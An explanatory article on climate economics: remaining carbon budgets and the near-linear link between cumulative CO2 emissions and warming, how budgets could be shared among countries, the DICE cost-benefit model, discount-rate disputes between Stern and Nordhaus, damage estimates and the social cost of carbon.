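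Myles Allen and colleagues, in *Warming caused by cumulative carbon emissions towards the trillionth tonne* (2009), ran a simple climate model through many emission schedules, using many settings consistent with past observations. Peak warming depended on total emissions and hardly at all on their timing. They estimated that a trillion tonnes of carbon, about half of which people had already emitted, would most likely cause peak warming of 2°C, with a 5% to 95% range of 1.3°C to 3.9°C.

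Malte Meinshausen and colleagues, in *Greenhouse-gas emission targets for limiting global warming to 2°C* (2009), included the other greenhouse gases and estimated the probability of exceeding 2°C for different totals of carbon dioxide emissions. The probability was 25% if the world emitted 1,000 billion tonnes between 2000 and 2049, and 50% if it emitted 1,440 billion tonnes. They also found that, to stay below 2°C, the world could burn less than half of its known, economically recoverable reserves of oil, gas and coal by 2050.

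In *The proportionality of global warming to cumulative carbon emissions* (2009), Damon Matthews and colleagues used more detailed models, which simulate the carbon cycle as well as the climate. They found that warming per tonne stayed nearly the same regardless of the concentration of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere or how fast it was changing. They estimated this slope at 1.0°C to 2.1°C per trillion tonnes of carbon.

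The three groups used different models and asked somewhat different questions, so their agreement was fairly persuasive. The IPCC adopted the near-linear relationship in 2013 and reaffirmed it in 2021. Allen and Matthews both co-wrote the 2026 update.

### Why emissions have to reach net zero

If warming follows the total, it continues for as long as the total grows. At 42 billion tonnes a year and 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, carbon dioxide adds about 0.19°C every decade. Halving emissions would halve that rate, but the temperature would keep rising. It stops rising only when people put no more carbon dioxide into the air than they take out, which is called net zero. The "net" means that carbon dioxide removal counts, such as planting forests or burning crops for energy and burying the carbon dioxide.

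The argument also depends on the fact that past emissions cause little delayed warming. *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement* cites the IPCC's finding that if people abruptly stopped emitting carbon dioxide, the global temperature would probably stay roughly constant for decades. The oceans' slow warming and their slow uptake of carbon dioxide again offset each other. Scientists call any warming or cooling that occurs after emissions stop the "zero emissions commitment". Their central estimate is zero, but the true value could be a tenth of a degree or more in either direction.

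Net zero is stricter than the 1992 convention's goal of stabilising concentrations. Holding the concentration steady would only require cutting emissions to the amount that the oceans and land absorb, but the temperature would keep rising as the oceans slowly warmed. With net zero emissions, the concentration falls, which cancels that further warming.

Stopping warming at any limit, even 3°C, requires net zero carbon dioxide emissions, though a higher limit allows more time to get there. The requirement is specific to carbon dioxide because it stays in the atmosphere for so long. Methane breaks down in about a decade, so steady methane emissions keep its concentration, and roughly its warming, steady. A carbon budget therefore counts only carbon dioxide and is adjusted for the warming from other gases.

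### Calculating what is left

The IPCC's 2021 assessment used a formula with five terms besides the temperature limit itself, and Forster and colleagues apply it with newer data:

budget = (limit − warming to date − future warming from other causes − zero emissions commitment) ÷ TCRE − feedbacks

| Term | What it covers | Value in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warming to date | Human-induced warming, average of 2016–2025 compared with 1850–1900 | 1.24°C |
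| Future warming from other causes | Methane, nitrous oxide and changes in air pollution | 0.10°C |
| Zero emissions commitment | Delayed warming from past carbon dioxide | 0°C |
| TCRE | Warming per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide | 0.45°C |
| Feedbacks | Processes that the other terms miss, such as thawing permafrost | 7 billion tonnes |

For a limit of 1.5°C, the bracket comes to 1.5 − 1.24 − 0.10 = 0.16°C. Dividing by 0.45 and multiplying by 1,000 gives 356 billion tonnes. This is the amount left from the middle of the 2016–2025 period, because 1.24°C is the average for those ten years. The world has emitted 213 billion tonnes since that midpoint. Subtracting those and the 7 billion for feedbacks leaves 136 billion tonnes.

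The published figure is 130 billion tonnes. Forster and colleagues round their budgets to the nearest 10 billion and calculate with more decimal places than they print. The gap is tiny for this calculation, since changing any of the temperatures by one hundredth of a degree moves the result by 22 billion tonnes, or about six months of emissions.

The inputs have changed over the years. *Simulation and evaluation of sustainable climate trajectories for aviation* (2021) uses nearly the same formula, with the same TCRE and the same 0.1°C for other causes. But it puts warming to date at 0.97°C, for a period ending in 2015, and sets aside 100 billion tonnes for feedbacks, compared with 7 billion in Forster and colleagues.

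### What moves the answer

Accepting an even chance of staying within the limit is a choice, and a rather risky one, because some island states regard the limit as a condition of their survival. Forster and colleagues also publish budgets for other odds.

| Chance of staying below the limit | 1.5°C | 1.7°C | 2°C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 33% | 210 | 650 | 1,310 |
| 50% | 130 | 500 | 1,050 |
| 67% | 80 | 390 | 860 |
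| 83% | 30 | 300 | 690 |
| 90% | 10 | 250 | 600 |

(Billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2026.)

A government that wants better odds has to allow for the possibility that carbon dioxide warms the planet more than the central estimate. For a 67% chance, the table implies a TCRE of about 0.53°C. Dividing 0.16 by 0.53 gives 302 billion tonnes, and subtracting 220 billion leaves 82 billion. For a 90% chance, the TCRE is about 0.70°C, which leaves almost nothing. At the current rate of emissions, the world will use up the 83% budget before the end of 2026, according to Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026).

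Even these odds are optimistic, because they cover only the uncertainty in TCRE. When Forster and colleagues add the uncertainty in the zero emissions commitment, in the other gases and in poorly understood feedbacks, some of the budgets for low temperature limits and high odds of meeting them become negative. A negative budget would mean the world has already emitted too much to meet the limit without removing carbon dioxide later.

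The Paris Agreement refers to pre-industrial levels but doesn't say which years it means or how to judge when the world has reached 1.5°C. The IPCC normally uses the average for 1850–1900 as its baseline, although a little warming probably took place in the century before. If that earlier warming came to 0.1°C and governments decided to count it, the budget would shrink by 222 billion tonnes and the 130 billion tonnes would be gone. Nothing in the treaty rules this out, but it would be slightly odd, because the IPCC's findings about harm at 1.5°C also use the 1850–1900 baseline, and a consistent change would raise the limit along with the warming.

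The budget also depends on which warming is counted. Forster and colleagues use human-induced warming, 1.24°C, which leaves out natural variations. Observed warming over the same decade was 1.26°C. Putting the observed figure into the formula instead cuts the budget by about 44 billion tonnes, a third of the total.

**The other gases.** The 0.10°C depends on forecasts about farming, gas leaks and air pollution. Forster and colleagues assume that between 2020 and 2050 the world cuts methane emissions by about half, nitrous oxide by about 20% and sulphur dioxide by about 80%. Sulphur dioxide forms particles that reflect sunlight, so cutting it is good for people's lungs but reveals warming that the particles had hidden. Without this cooling, greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the planet by more than 1.6°C by 2025.

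Depending on how successful these cuts are, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes higher or lower. In the formula, the 0.10°C could be as little as 0.01°C or as much as 0.19°C. For 1.5°C, the plausible error from this term alone is larger than the whole budget. If the world fails to cut methane from cattle and gas wells, the carbon dioxide budget could run out even if no extra coal is burned.

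If the natural carbon sinks, the oceans and land, absorb less in future, each tonne emitted will cause more warming. *Leveraging Multi-Model Land-Use Emissions Reveals a Rising Airborne Fraction of Atmospheric CO2* (2026) approximates the effect by treating the budget as inversely proportional to the share of emitted CO2 that stays in the air. If that share averaged 48% over the remaining emissions rather than 44%, the budget would fall by 1 − 0.44/0.48, or about 8%. This is a rough guide, and subtracting the full 8% from the figures above would be wrong because the climate models used to estimate TCRE already include some weakening of the sinks.

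### From 500 billion tonnes to 130 billion

In its 2021 assessment, the IPCC put the budget for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C at 500 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the start of 2020. Six years later it was 370 billion tonnes smaller. Forster and colleagues attribute about 250 billion tonnes of that, or roughly two thirds, to actual emissions. The rest comes from revised estimates. Better models of air pollution account for another 100 billion or so, because in them the particles offset more warming than scientists had thought, so cleaning the air will add more warming. A newer set of emission scenarios removed about 10 billion, and a slightly higher estimate of warming to date removed a few tens of billions. (The parts are approximate and don't add up exactly.)

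Revisions have also enlarged the budget. In 2014 the IPCC estimated that people could emit 400 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2011 onward and have at least a 66% chance of staying below 1.5°C. At current emissions that budget would have run out around 2020. Another of the IPCC's methods gave a total budget of 2,250 billion tonnes from 1870, of which people had emitted 2,235 billion, give or take 240 billion, by the end of 2017. *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals* points out that these results were hard to believe when the world had warmed by only about 1°C.

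When the budget is counted from the 19th century, the amount remaining is a small difference between two large and uncertain numbers. The review in *1.5 °C carbon budget dependent on carbon cycle uncertainty* (2018) found plausible totals for 1.5°C ranging from about 500 to 1,100 billion tonnes of carbon, or roughly 1,800 to 4,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. That year the IPCC's special report on 1.5°C started from the warming to date and calculated only the remainder. For a 66% chance, this was about 420 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from 2018, according to *Multiscale Orientation Values for Biodiversity, Climate and Water* (2024). The older figure would have left about 120 billion tonnes by then, so the change of method added about seven years of emissions.

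The most recent revision left the estimate at 130 billion tonnes, the same figure Forster's group had given a year earlier, counting from the start of 2025, even though the world had since emitted about 42 billion tonnes. According to Climate Change Tracker, human-induced warming had risen less than expected in the new assessment, partly because one of the main temperature records had been routinely updated. Under the formula, lowering the warming estimate by only two hundredths of a degree offsets a year of global emissions.

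Errors in the emissions data matter much less. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) reports that scientists have raised their estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because ageing cement reabsorbs less carbon dioxide than they had thought. Over the five years since the middle of 2016–2025, that adds up to 1.5 billion tonnes, or about two weeks of emissions.

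### Why another estimate is 170 billion

The Global Carbon Project, a network of researchers who publish yearly accounts of where carbon dioxide comes from and where it goes, also estimates the remaining budget. *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (Friedlingstein, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) gives 170 billion tonnes for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C, 525 billion for 1.7°C and 1,055 billion for 2°C. The 170 billion and the 130 billion from Forster and colleagues are estimates of the same budget, counted from the same date.

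The higher figure is probably an average of two older ones, each reduced by emissions since. The IPCC's 500 billion tonnes from 2020, less about 250 billion emitted since, leaves 250 billion. The 130 billion that Forster's group had estimated a year earlier, less 42 billion emitted in 2025, leaves 88 billion. The average is 169 billion. If so, the Global Carbon Project gives half the weight to a 2021 assessment that predates the revised pollution models. This keeps its estimate steadier from year to year, but the figure from Forster and colleagues is probably a better guide to the current evidence.

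The next edition appeared on 10 November 2026. According to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026), the budget for 1.5°C is now 150 billion tonnes, less than four years of emissions at the current rate. The same averaging gives nearly the same result. Subtracting the 43.3 billion tonnes projected for 2026 from the IPCC's remainder and from the 130 billion leaves 207 billion and 87 billion, which average 147 billion. This suggests that the 150 billion is counted from the start of 2027. Comparing the two headline figures of 2026 without checking their start dates might give the impression that the budget had grown by 20 billion tonnes since June.

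*Emergent constraints on carbon budgets as a function of global warming* uses a different method and finds a larger budget. Across climate models, the more carbon it takes to produce the warming seen so far, the more it tends to take to reach 2°C. The paper therefore uses real emissions and warming to date to narrow the models' range. Its central budget for 1.5°C is about 46 billion tonnes of carbon higher than the IPCC's, though still within the IPCC's likely range. The difference is about 170 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or four years of emissions.

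### Dividing the budget among countries

Even if every government accepted the figure of 130 billion tonnes, they would still have to decide who may emit it. One rule gives each person in the world an equal share. Another divides the budget in proportion to countries' current emissions, so that all of them have to cut at the same pace. Hausfather and Friedlingstein put the shares of present fossil emissions at 32% for China, 13% for the United States, 8% for India and 6% for the European Union. The table uses rounded populations of 1.42 billion for China, 350 million for the United States, 1.46 billion for India and 450 million for the European Union, in a world of 8.2 billion.

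| | By present emissions | By equal shares per person | How long the equal share lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | 42 | 22–23 | just under 2 years |
| United States | 17 | 5–6 | about 1 year |
| India | 10 | 23 | 7 to 8 years |
| European Union | 8 | 7 | about 3 years |
| Rest of the world | 53 | 71–72 | 4 to 5 years |

(Billions of tonnes of carbon dioxide. The last column assumes that fossil emissions stay at their 2025 level.)

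The change of rule more than doubles India's allowance, cuts the United States' allowance by two thirds, and barely changes the European Union's. Both columns add up to 130 billion tonnes, so the warming is the same under either rule, and no measurement of the climate could show which rule is right.

Equal shares reflect the idea that the atmosphere belongs to everyone, but they don't allow for the fact that Americans can't replace all their power stations and cars within a year. Dividing by present emissions is easier on existing industries, but it rewards countries for having polluted heavily and would leave Indians with less energy than Americans until the budget ran out. Neither rule accounts for past emissions. The United States has about 4% of the world's people but has produced roughly a quarter of all fossil carbon dioxide so far. If the whole historical total were divided equally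 per person, the country would already have far exceeded its allowance.

Even under the rule about present emissions, governments must decide which emissions to include. The percentages above leave out deforestation and other changes in land use. Brazil, Indonesia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo account for about 57% of emissions from those sources, so their shares would rise if governments included those emissions.

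People who need a number for a particular project usually just choose a rule for dividing up the world budget. *Future Life-Cycle Greenhouse Gas Emission Scenarios for the Austrian Building Stock* uses equal shares per person because researchers widely accept them as a reasonable compromise. This gives Austria's buildings a budget of 49 to 104 million tonnes for 1.5°C and 214 to 338 million for 2°C. The study of aviation includes the industry's share of the world budget as a variable in its equations, which is probably more candid because readers can see how the answer changes with the share.

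### False precision and delay

Some critics object to the budget itself. The 2021 article *Threshold, budget and deadline* argues that the budget turns a subjective judgement about danger into a number that looks objective because a climate model produced it. The choice of 1.5°C rested on values as well as evidence, but readers can't tell that from a figure such as 130 billion tonnes.

The number also looks more exact than it is. Forster and colleagues give a likely range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C for human-induced warming to date. If nothing else in the formula changes, the lower end gives a budget of about 670 billion tonnes and the upper end a deficit of about 440 billion. Glen Peters, a climate researcher at the CICERO centre in Oslo, made a similar point in *Beyond carbon budgets* (2018). One study found that the world had 20 years of current emissions left for 1.5°C and another found that it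 had none, and Peters considered both defensible.

This criticism is right about 1.5°C, and it gets stronger as the world approaches the limit, because the budget shrinks while the errors stay about the same size in tonnes. An error of 200 billion tonnes is already more than the whole 1.5°C budget. It is about a fifth of the 2°C budget, which is a large error but still leaves a usable figure. The June 2026 estimate shows that very little of the 1.5°C budget is left, but it is too uncertain for the difference between 130 and 170 billion tonnes to be meaningful.

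The other worry is that a budget could encourage governments to delay cutting emissions. A government that reads that the world may still emit hundreds of billions of tonnes might feel free to keep emitting. The revisions make this worse. A finance minister who saw the budget grow by seven years of emissions in 2018, or saw it stay at 130 billion tonnes through a year of record emissions, could reasonably hope for more upward revisions.

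Defenders of the budget can answer that it also measures the effect of delay. With the 860 billion tonnes that give a 67% chance of staying below 2°C, emissions falling in a straight line from today's level would have to reach zero in about 41 years. After a five-year delay, they would have to reach zero in 31 years, so each year's cut would be about a third larger. A temperature limit alone doesn't show this, and neither does a promise to reach net zero by some distant date, since a country can emit almost any amount before then and still keep the promise.

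The relationship between total emissions and warming also means that further cuts are always useful. Because 1.5°C is a limit and not a known threshold, nothing sudden happens in the atmosphere on the day the budget runs out. An extra 100 billion tonnes causes about 0.045°C of warming whether the world emits it just before that day or just after. Governments' record on cutting emissions since 2009 is not encouraging. Annual emissions have grown by about 0.3% a year over the past decade, more slowly than in the decade before, but the Global Carbon Project projects another record high for 2026.

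## Cost-benefit models: the best level of warming and the price of a tonne

Researchers can calculate a carbon budget only after somebody has chosen a temperature limit. They use cost-benefit models to try to calculate the limit itself, whereas other integrated assessment models take the limit as given and compute a route to it. Cost-benefit models put a money value on the damage from warming and on the cost of preventing it, then compute the amount of warming that would leave people best off overall. The same equations give the social cost of carbon, which is the money value of the damage from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide.

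The best-known of these models is DICE, the Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus built the first version around 1990, about fifteen years after he tentatively suggested 2°C, and won the Nobel prize in economics in 2018. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the current version, DICE-2023, which treats the world as a single economy making a single product.

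### The equations of DICE

World output depends on the number of workers, the capital they use and their productivity. Damage from warming and the cost of climate policy each take a share of it:

output = (1 − policy cost) × (1 − damage) × productivity × capital^0.3 × labour^0.7

Population and productivity come from outside forecasts, so warming does not affect either one or slow the arrival of new technology. It does reduce each year's output, which leaves a little less to invest.

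Emissions follow from output:

emissions = (carbon intensity × output + land-use emissions) × (1 − μ)

Carbon intensity is the carbon dioxide released per dollar of output. It falls by about 1.5% a year at first, even without new policies. The symbol μ is the share of emissions that climate policy prevents, which Barrage and Nordhaus put at 5% in 2020.

The cost of preventing emissions rises steeply. An earlier working-paper version, *Policies, Projections, and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023), prints the numbers for 2020:

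policy cost as a share of output = 0.109 × μ^2.6

Halving emissions would have cost 1.8% of world output that year and eliminating them 10.9%, so the second half would have cost five times as much as the first. The last tonnes require a "backstop" technology that can replace all fossil fuels at a high price. Barrage and Nordhaus take that price, $515 a tonne in 2050, from more detailed energy models. As technology improves, the cost of eliminating emissions falls to 2.7% of output by 2100.

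The carbon dioxide then enters four reservoirs that together determine how quickly it leaves the air. Unlike earlier versions of DICE, the 2023 version accounts for the oceans and land absorbing a smaller share of emissions as they accumulate. In the research behind the change, 30% of a release of 100 billion tonnes of carbon remained in the air after a century, compared with 70% of a release of 5,000 billion tonnes. Two more equations convert the trapped heat into a temperature, one for the fast response of the climate and one for the slow response of the deep ocean. In the model, doubling carbon dioxide eventually warms the planet by 3.0°C.

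The damage function links the temperature back to output:

damage as a share of output = 0.003467 × T²

T is warming since 1765. At 3°C the damage is 0.003467 × 9 = 0.0312, or 3.1% of world output. At 6°C it is 0.003467 × 36 = 0.1248, or 12.5%. Doubling the warming quadruples the damage, because the function squares T.

Of the 3.1%, 1.6 percentage points come from published studies of climate damage and 1 point comes from a study of tipping points. The remaining half point is a judgemental adjustment for everything the studies leave out, which for most of them includes extreme events, ocean acidification, the loss of species and social unrest.

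The model's users also need a way to compare consumption in different years. DICE converts consumption per person, c, into welfare with a formula in which an extra dollar matters less to someone who is already rich:

welfare per person = c^(1 − φ) ÷ (1 − φ)

The working paper sets φ at 1.5, so an extra dollar adds about 35% as much welfare for someone with twice as much to spend. Future generations in DICE are richer than the present one, so φ gives their losses less weight, and a discount factor reduces the weight further. Total welfare is the sum, over all periods, of population × welfare per person × discount factor.

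The model represents everyone alive in a given period as one average person, so a $1,000 loss counts the same for a farmer in Bangladesh as for a banker in Zurich. The parameter φ is meant to reflect that the same loss hurts a poorer person more, but the model applies it only between centuries, not between countries.

### From the equations to a temperature and a price

A computer program adjusts the share of emissions prevented and the share of output saved in each five-year period until no further change would raise total welfare. According to Barrage and Nordhaus, running eleven 500-year scenarios takes 12 seconds on a high-end PC from 2021. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus* explains that at the optimum, preventing the last tonne in every period costs as much as the damage it would have done. If it cost less, it would be worth cutting emissions further.

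The published results for 2050 show this fairly well. With the cost formula above, preventing the last tonne costs the backstop price times μ^1.6. The optimal policy prevents 39% of emissions in 2050, so the last tonne costs $515 × 0.39^1.6, or about $114. Barrage and Nordhaus report an optimal carbon price of $115 and a social cost of carbon of $125, which in theory should be equal. The small gap presumably arises because one value of μ has to cover methane and other gases as well as carbon dioxide.

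To calculate the social cost of carbon, a model adds a tonne of emissions in one year and traces the loss of consumption in every year after it. The early losses are easy to estimate by hand. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes, one tonne warms the planet by 0.45 trillionths of a degree. At today's temperature, further warming adds damage at a rate of about 0.86% of world output per degree. With output at about $130 trillion, that is $1.1 trillion a year per degree, so one tonne costs roughly 50 cents a year. The warming lasts for centuries, and the yearly damage grows as the economy and the temperature do. The discounted losses add up to $66 for a tonne emitted in 2020 under current policies.

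| Policy in DICE-2023 | Warming in 2100 | Damage in 2100, share of output | Gain over current policies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current policies | 3.6°C | 4.4% | – |
| Paris pledges, extended | about 3°C | 3.1% | $85 trillion |
| Cost-benefit optimum | 2.6°C | 2.3% | $120 trillion |
| 2°C limit | 2.0°C | 1.4% | $107 trillion |

The gains are present values in 2019 dollars. The optimum beats the 2°C limit by about $12 trillion, or only 0.2% of the $6,659 trillion that the world's present and future consumption is worth in the model. Barrage and Nordhaus point out that the "wealth hill" is flat near the top, meaning that policies close to the optimum produce nearly the same gains. The finding that governments should do far more than they do now is much more secure than the finding that they should aim for 2.6°C. Both findings assume that every country adopts the same carbon price from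 2025, which Barrage and Nordhaus call highly optimistic.

The modelling did not produce a realistic result for 1.5°C. Emissions would have to fall almost to zero within five years, which would require either a collapse of world output by about 75% or implausibly fast cuts.

### Stern against Nordhaus on discounting

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern published a review for the British government that recommended much faster cuts than Nordhaus did. Most of the disagreement came from the discount rate. In models of this kind, the rate follows from a short formula:

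discount rate = ρ + φ × growth of consumption per person

The symbol ρ is the rate at which the model reduces the weight of people's welfare simply because they live later. Stern used 0.1% for ρ, 1 for φ and 1.3% for growth, which gives a discount rate of 1.4%. The 2016 version of DICE used 1.5% for ρ and 1.45 for φ, and consumption per person grew at a little under 1.9%, so the discount rate averaged 4.2% over the century. Comparisons with Stern often use 4.3% for Nordhaus.

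Suppose that warming will cause $1 trillion of damage in 100 years. Its value today is

at 1.4%: $1 trillion ÷ 1.014^100 = $1 trillion ÷ 4.02 = $249 billion

at 4.3%: $1 trillion ÷ 1.043^100 = $1 trillion ÷ 67.4 = $15 billion

A government using Stern's discount rate should be willing to spend $200 billion now to prevent the damage, while one using 4.3% should refuse to spend even $20 billion, though the two may agree completely about the climate and the size of the loss.

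Stern defends a low ρ on ethical grounds. He argues that a person's suffering matters equally whether they are born in 1990 or 2090, and that the only good reason to count later suffering less is that humanity might not survive that long. Even a rate of 0.1% a year is pessimistic, since it corresponds to an almost 10% chance of extinction within a century.

Nordhaus set ρ and φ so that the model's interest rate matches the returns people earn in real markets. He reasoned that money spent on preventing climate damage could be invested elsewhere instead. If ordinary investments return 4.3% a year, $15 billion invested today will grow to $1 trillion in a century, enough to compensate the people harmed. Spending $200 billion to prevent the same harm would waste money that could have made those people far richer. Nordhaus also objected that a rate as low as Stern's implies that people today should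 save much more of their income for every purpose, not only for climate.

The argument about investment holds if somebody actually invests the money and later gives it to the victims. Nobody has set up such a fund, and the returns on capital go to its owners, who may not be the people whose villages flood. Market rates also reflect choices that people alive now make, mostly about their own lifetimes, so they are good evidence of how patient those people are but weak evidence of what they owe to others. Still, Stern's approach requires modellers to choose ρ and φ by moral reasoning, about which people disagree at least as much.

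The positions have since moved closer, and part of the dispute is now about how to adjust for risk. Barrage and Nordhaus start from a risk-free return of 2% and add half of a 5% risk premium, which gives a discount rate of 4.5% in the near term, declining later. The half is their estimate of how closely the payoff from climate investments follows the wider economy, and they admit that it has little empirical basis. If cutting emissions is more like insurance, and pays off most when the economy does badly, the premium should be zero or negative.

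The DICE results for constant discount rates show that removing the premium makes a large difference. The last column gives the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimates, from *EPA Values for the social cost of greenhouse gases*.

| Discount rate | DICE-2023 | Environmental Protection Agency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $32 | |
| 4% | $49 | |
| 3% | $87 | |
| 2.5% | | $120 |
| 2% | $176 | $190 |
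| 1.5% | | $340 |
| 1% | $485 | |

(Damage per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, in 2019 dollars for DICE and 2020 dollars for the agency. The agency's rates decline slightly over time.)

At a 2% discount rate, the two estimates are within 10% of each other, although the agency used different models. Barrage and Nordhaus call this agreement surprising. It may reflect shared sources as much as accuracy, but it shows that the discount rate explains most of the difference between their $66 and the agency's $190. The rate also affects how cheap it looks to leave carbon dioxide removal to later generations.

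### How the optimum moved

The optimal level of warming has changed a lot between versions of Nordhaus's DICE model. Hänsel, Drupp and colleagues (2020), in *Climate Economics Support for the UN Climate Targets*, quote his conclusion from DICE-2016 that the world should aim for 3.5°C in 2100. That optimum was 0.2°C higher than in the 2013 version, according to *Paris Climate Agreement passes the cost-benefit test*. In DICE-2023 it is 2.6°C.

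In the seven years between those versions, Barrage and Nordhaus almost doubled the damage coefficient, partly by adding the study of tipping points. They also lowered the discount rate slightly and allowed policy to reduce methane and other gases as well as industrial carbon dioxide. The climate and the model's basic structure changed little over the same period.

Hänsel and colleagues had already shown how sensitive the answer was to its assumptions. They kept the DICE framework but corrected its carbon cycle and its treatment of heat, and used higher damage estimates. They also replaced Nordhaus's values for ρ and φ with a range of expert views on how to weigh the welfare of different generations. About three quarters of those views led to an optimal policy consistent with 2°C, and about a third to one consistent with 1.5°C. Their result is a distribution because experts disagree about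 ethics, which seems a more honest way to report it than a single temperature.

Barrage and Nordhaus also find that the 2°C limit passes the cost-benefit test in DICE-2023 if the discount rate is 2%, or if damage at 3°C is 9% of output instead of 3.1%. The 9% figure comes from Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner's review of damage studies. Barrage and Nordhaus consider the figure reasonable but have reservations about how Howard and Sterner selected and analysed the studies.

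The optimum also doesn't mark a threshold where warming becomes dangerous. The damage function in DICE is a smooth curve, so nothing changes suddenly at 2°C, 2.6°C or any other temperature. Barrage and Nordhaus note that a strict 2°C limit is equivalent to a damage function with a sharp kink at 2°C. Somebody who believes in a threshold there would have to add it to the equation, so the model's results couldn't be independent evidence for it.

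### How much is behind the damage function

Robert Pindyck, an economist at MIT, argued in *Climate Change Policy* (2013) that we learn "very little" about climate policy from the models. He called the discount rate arbitrary and the damage functions "completely ad hoc, with no theoretical or empirical foundation". He also thought the models were no help in assessing the possibility of a catastrophe, which he saw as the main reason to worry.

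The damage estimate for 6°C is the easiest to criticize. Barrage and Nordhaus fitted their curve to estimates for warming of 1°C to 4°C, and the 12.5% loss at 6°C extrapolates from that curve by multiplying the value at 3°C by four. Six degrees is more than the difference between the last ice age and the pre-industrial climate, which the German council puts at 4.2°C. Yet with a 12.5% loss, an economy that grows by 2% a year would still be 6.3 times as large as today's after a century, compared with 7.2 times without the loss. The economist Martin Weitzman thought that 6°C might reduce world output by half. His figure is also a guess, but we have no data from a world with eight billion people and 6°C of warming that could rule it out.

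Barrage and Nordhaus concede much of this. They call damage the thorniest issue in climate economics, and in the working paper they attach a "warning label" to the damage function at high temperatures. But they argue that their scenarios all stay within 4°C for the first hundred years, so the shape of the curve above that has little effect on the results. They also say that damage estimates, however poor, are indispensable for deciding how much to spend on cutting emissions. A government that refuses to use a number still has to decide on a carbon tax or a fuel standard, and its decision will implicitly rely on some view of the damage.

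Another defence is that modellers can treat the uncertain inputs as ranges, run the model thousands of times and report the spread of results. Pindyck (2017), in *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, replied that this "would buy us nothing" when nobody knows the key relationships. That seems too strong for warming of 2°C or 3°C, where some evidence supports the ranges, but it is about right for 6°C. Varying the coefficient 0.003467 shows what happens if the damage is larger or smaller, but in every run the damage still rises with the square of the temperature.

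*The mortality cost of carbon* adds some of the missing damage, deaths from heat and cold, to DICE-2016 and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The paper also counts the deaths from each tonne directly. Unlike the social cost of carbon, that measure needs neither a discount rate nor a price on a human life.

Recent estimates of climate damage from economic data are mostly larger than those in DICE. In a 2024 working paper, Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that 1°C of warming lowers world output by about 12%, and put the social cost of carbon above $1,000 a tonne. In DICE-2023, one more degree on top of today's warming lowers output by about 1.2%. Earlier studies had mostly compared a country's hot years with its cooler years. Bilal and Känzig used natural variation in the global average temperature, which is more closely linked to extreme weather. But the planet has only one temperature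 record, so there are few independent events to learn from. A permanent degree of warming might also have different effects from a temporary one, because people might adapt to it or the losses might accumulate.

A study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, published in *Nature* in April 2024, shows why such estimates should be treated with caution. It projected that climate change would reduce average incomes by 19% within 26 years, almost regardless of future emissions. One published critique traced much of this result to faulty economic data for Uzbekistan, and another argued that the uncertainty ranges were too narrow. Retraction Watch (2025) quotes the three researchers as saying that they broadly agreed with the criticisms and had corrected the data and the method. Bloomberg's *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) reports that the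 corrected version showed a smaller loss.

*Nature* judged the changes too extensive for a correction, so the three researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 and planned to submit a new version, according to *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) from their employer, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research. By then the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial supervisors, had built the estimates into its climate scenarios. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* argues that a dispute over the size of the damage doesn't remove the threat. That is true, but a result that depends so heavily on data from Uzbekistan should make people cautious about every estimate of this type, including those that suit their politics.

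### Weitzman's objection: unlikely catastrophes

A better estimate of the damage at 3°C would not rule out the small chance of something far worse. Weitzman argued in 2009 that this chance could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

The argument depends on how fast outcomes become less likely as they become worse. Suppose each catastrophe in a series leaves people with a hundredth of the consumption left by the one before. With φ at 1.5, each is ten times as bad for welfare as the last. If each is also a hundred times less likely, its contribution to the expected loss shrinks by a factor of ten at every step, and the worst cases hardly matter. But if each is only five times less likely, its contribution doubles at every step. The expected loss then has no upper limit, and society should be willing to give up almost everything to reduce the risk.

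Weitzman thought the second pattern was plausible for the climate because nobody has observed what happens after carbon dioxide rises so far and so fast. A few decades of data can't rule out very high climate sensitivity or very high damage.

Nordhaus replied that the infinite loss comes partly from the welfare formula, which treats having almost nothing as infinitely bad. People don't behave as though they believed this, since they accept a small risk of death when they drive to the shops, and governments spend only modest sums on watching for asteroids, which could also end civilisation. If the modeller limits how bad an outcome can be, the loss becomes finite.

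This reply refutes the claim that the cost of warming is literally infinite, and Weitzman largely accepted this. But the calculated optimum is still unreliable, because it depends on where the modeller puts the floor and how likely the worst cases are, and there is little evidence for either. DICE-2023 accounts for catastrophe mainly by adding an average loss of 1% of output at 3°C for tipping points. Somebody who takes Weitzman seriously would treat emission cuts more like fire insurance, which most households buy even though they will probably lose money on it. That would be a reason to choose a cautious temperature limit, but it doesn't determine what the limit should be.

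### The American price of a tonne

These disputes mattered for regulation in the United States, where federal agencies multiplied the social cost of carbon by the emissions a rule would prevent and compared the result with the rule's cost. At $190 a tonne, a rule that prevents 10 million tonnes of emissions and costs $1 billion would pass, because its climate benefits would be worth $1.9 billion. At $51 a tonne, those benefits would be worth only $510 million, and the rule would fail unless it had other benefits, such as cleaner air.

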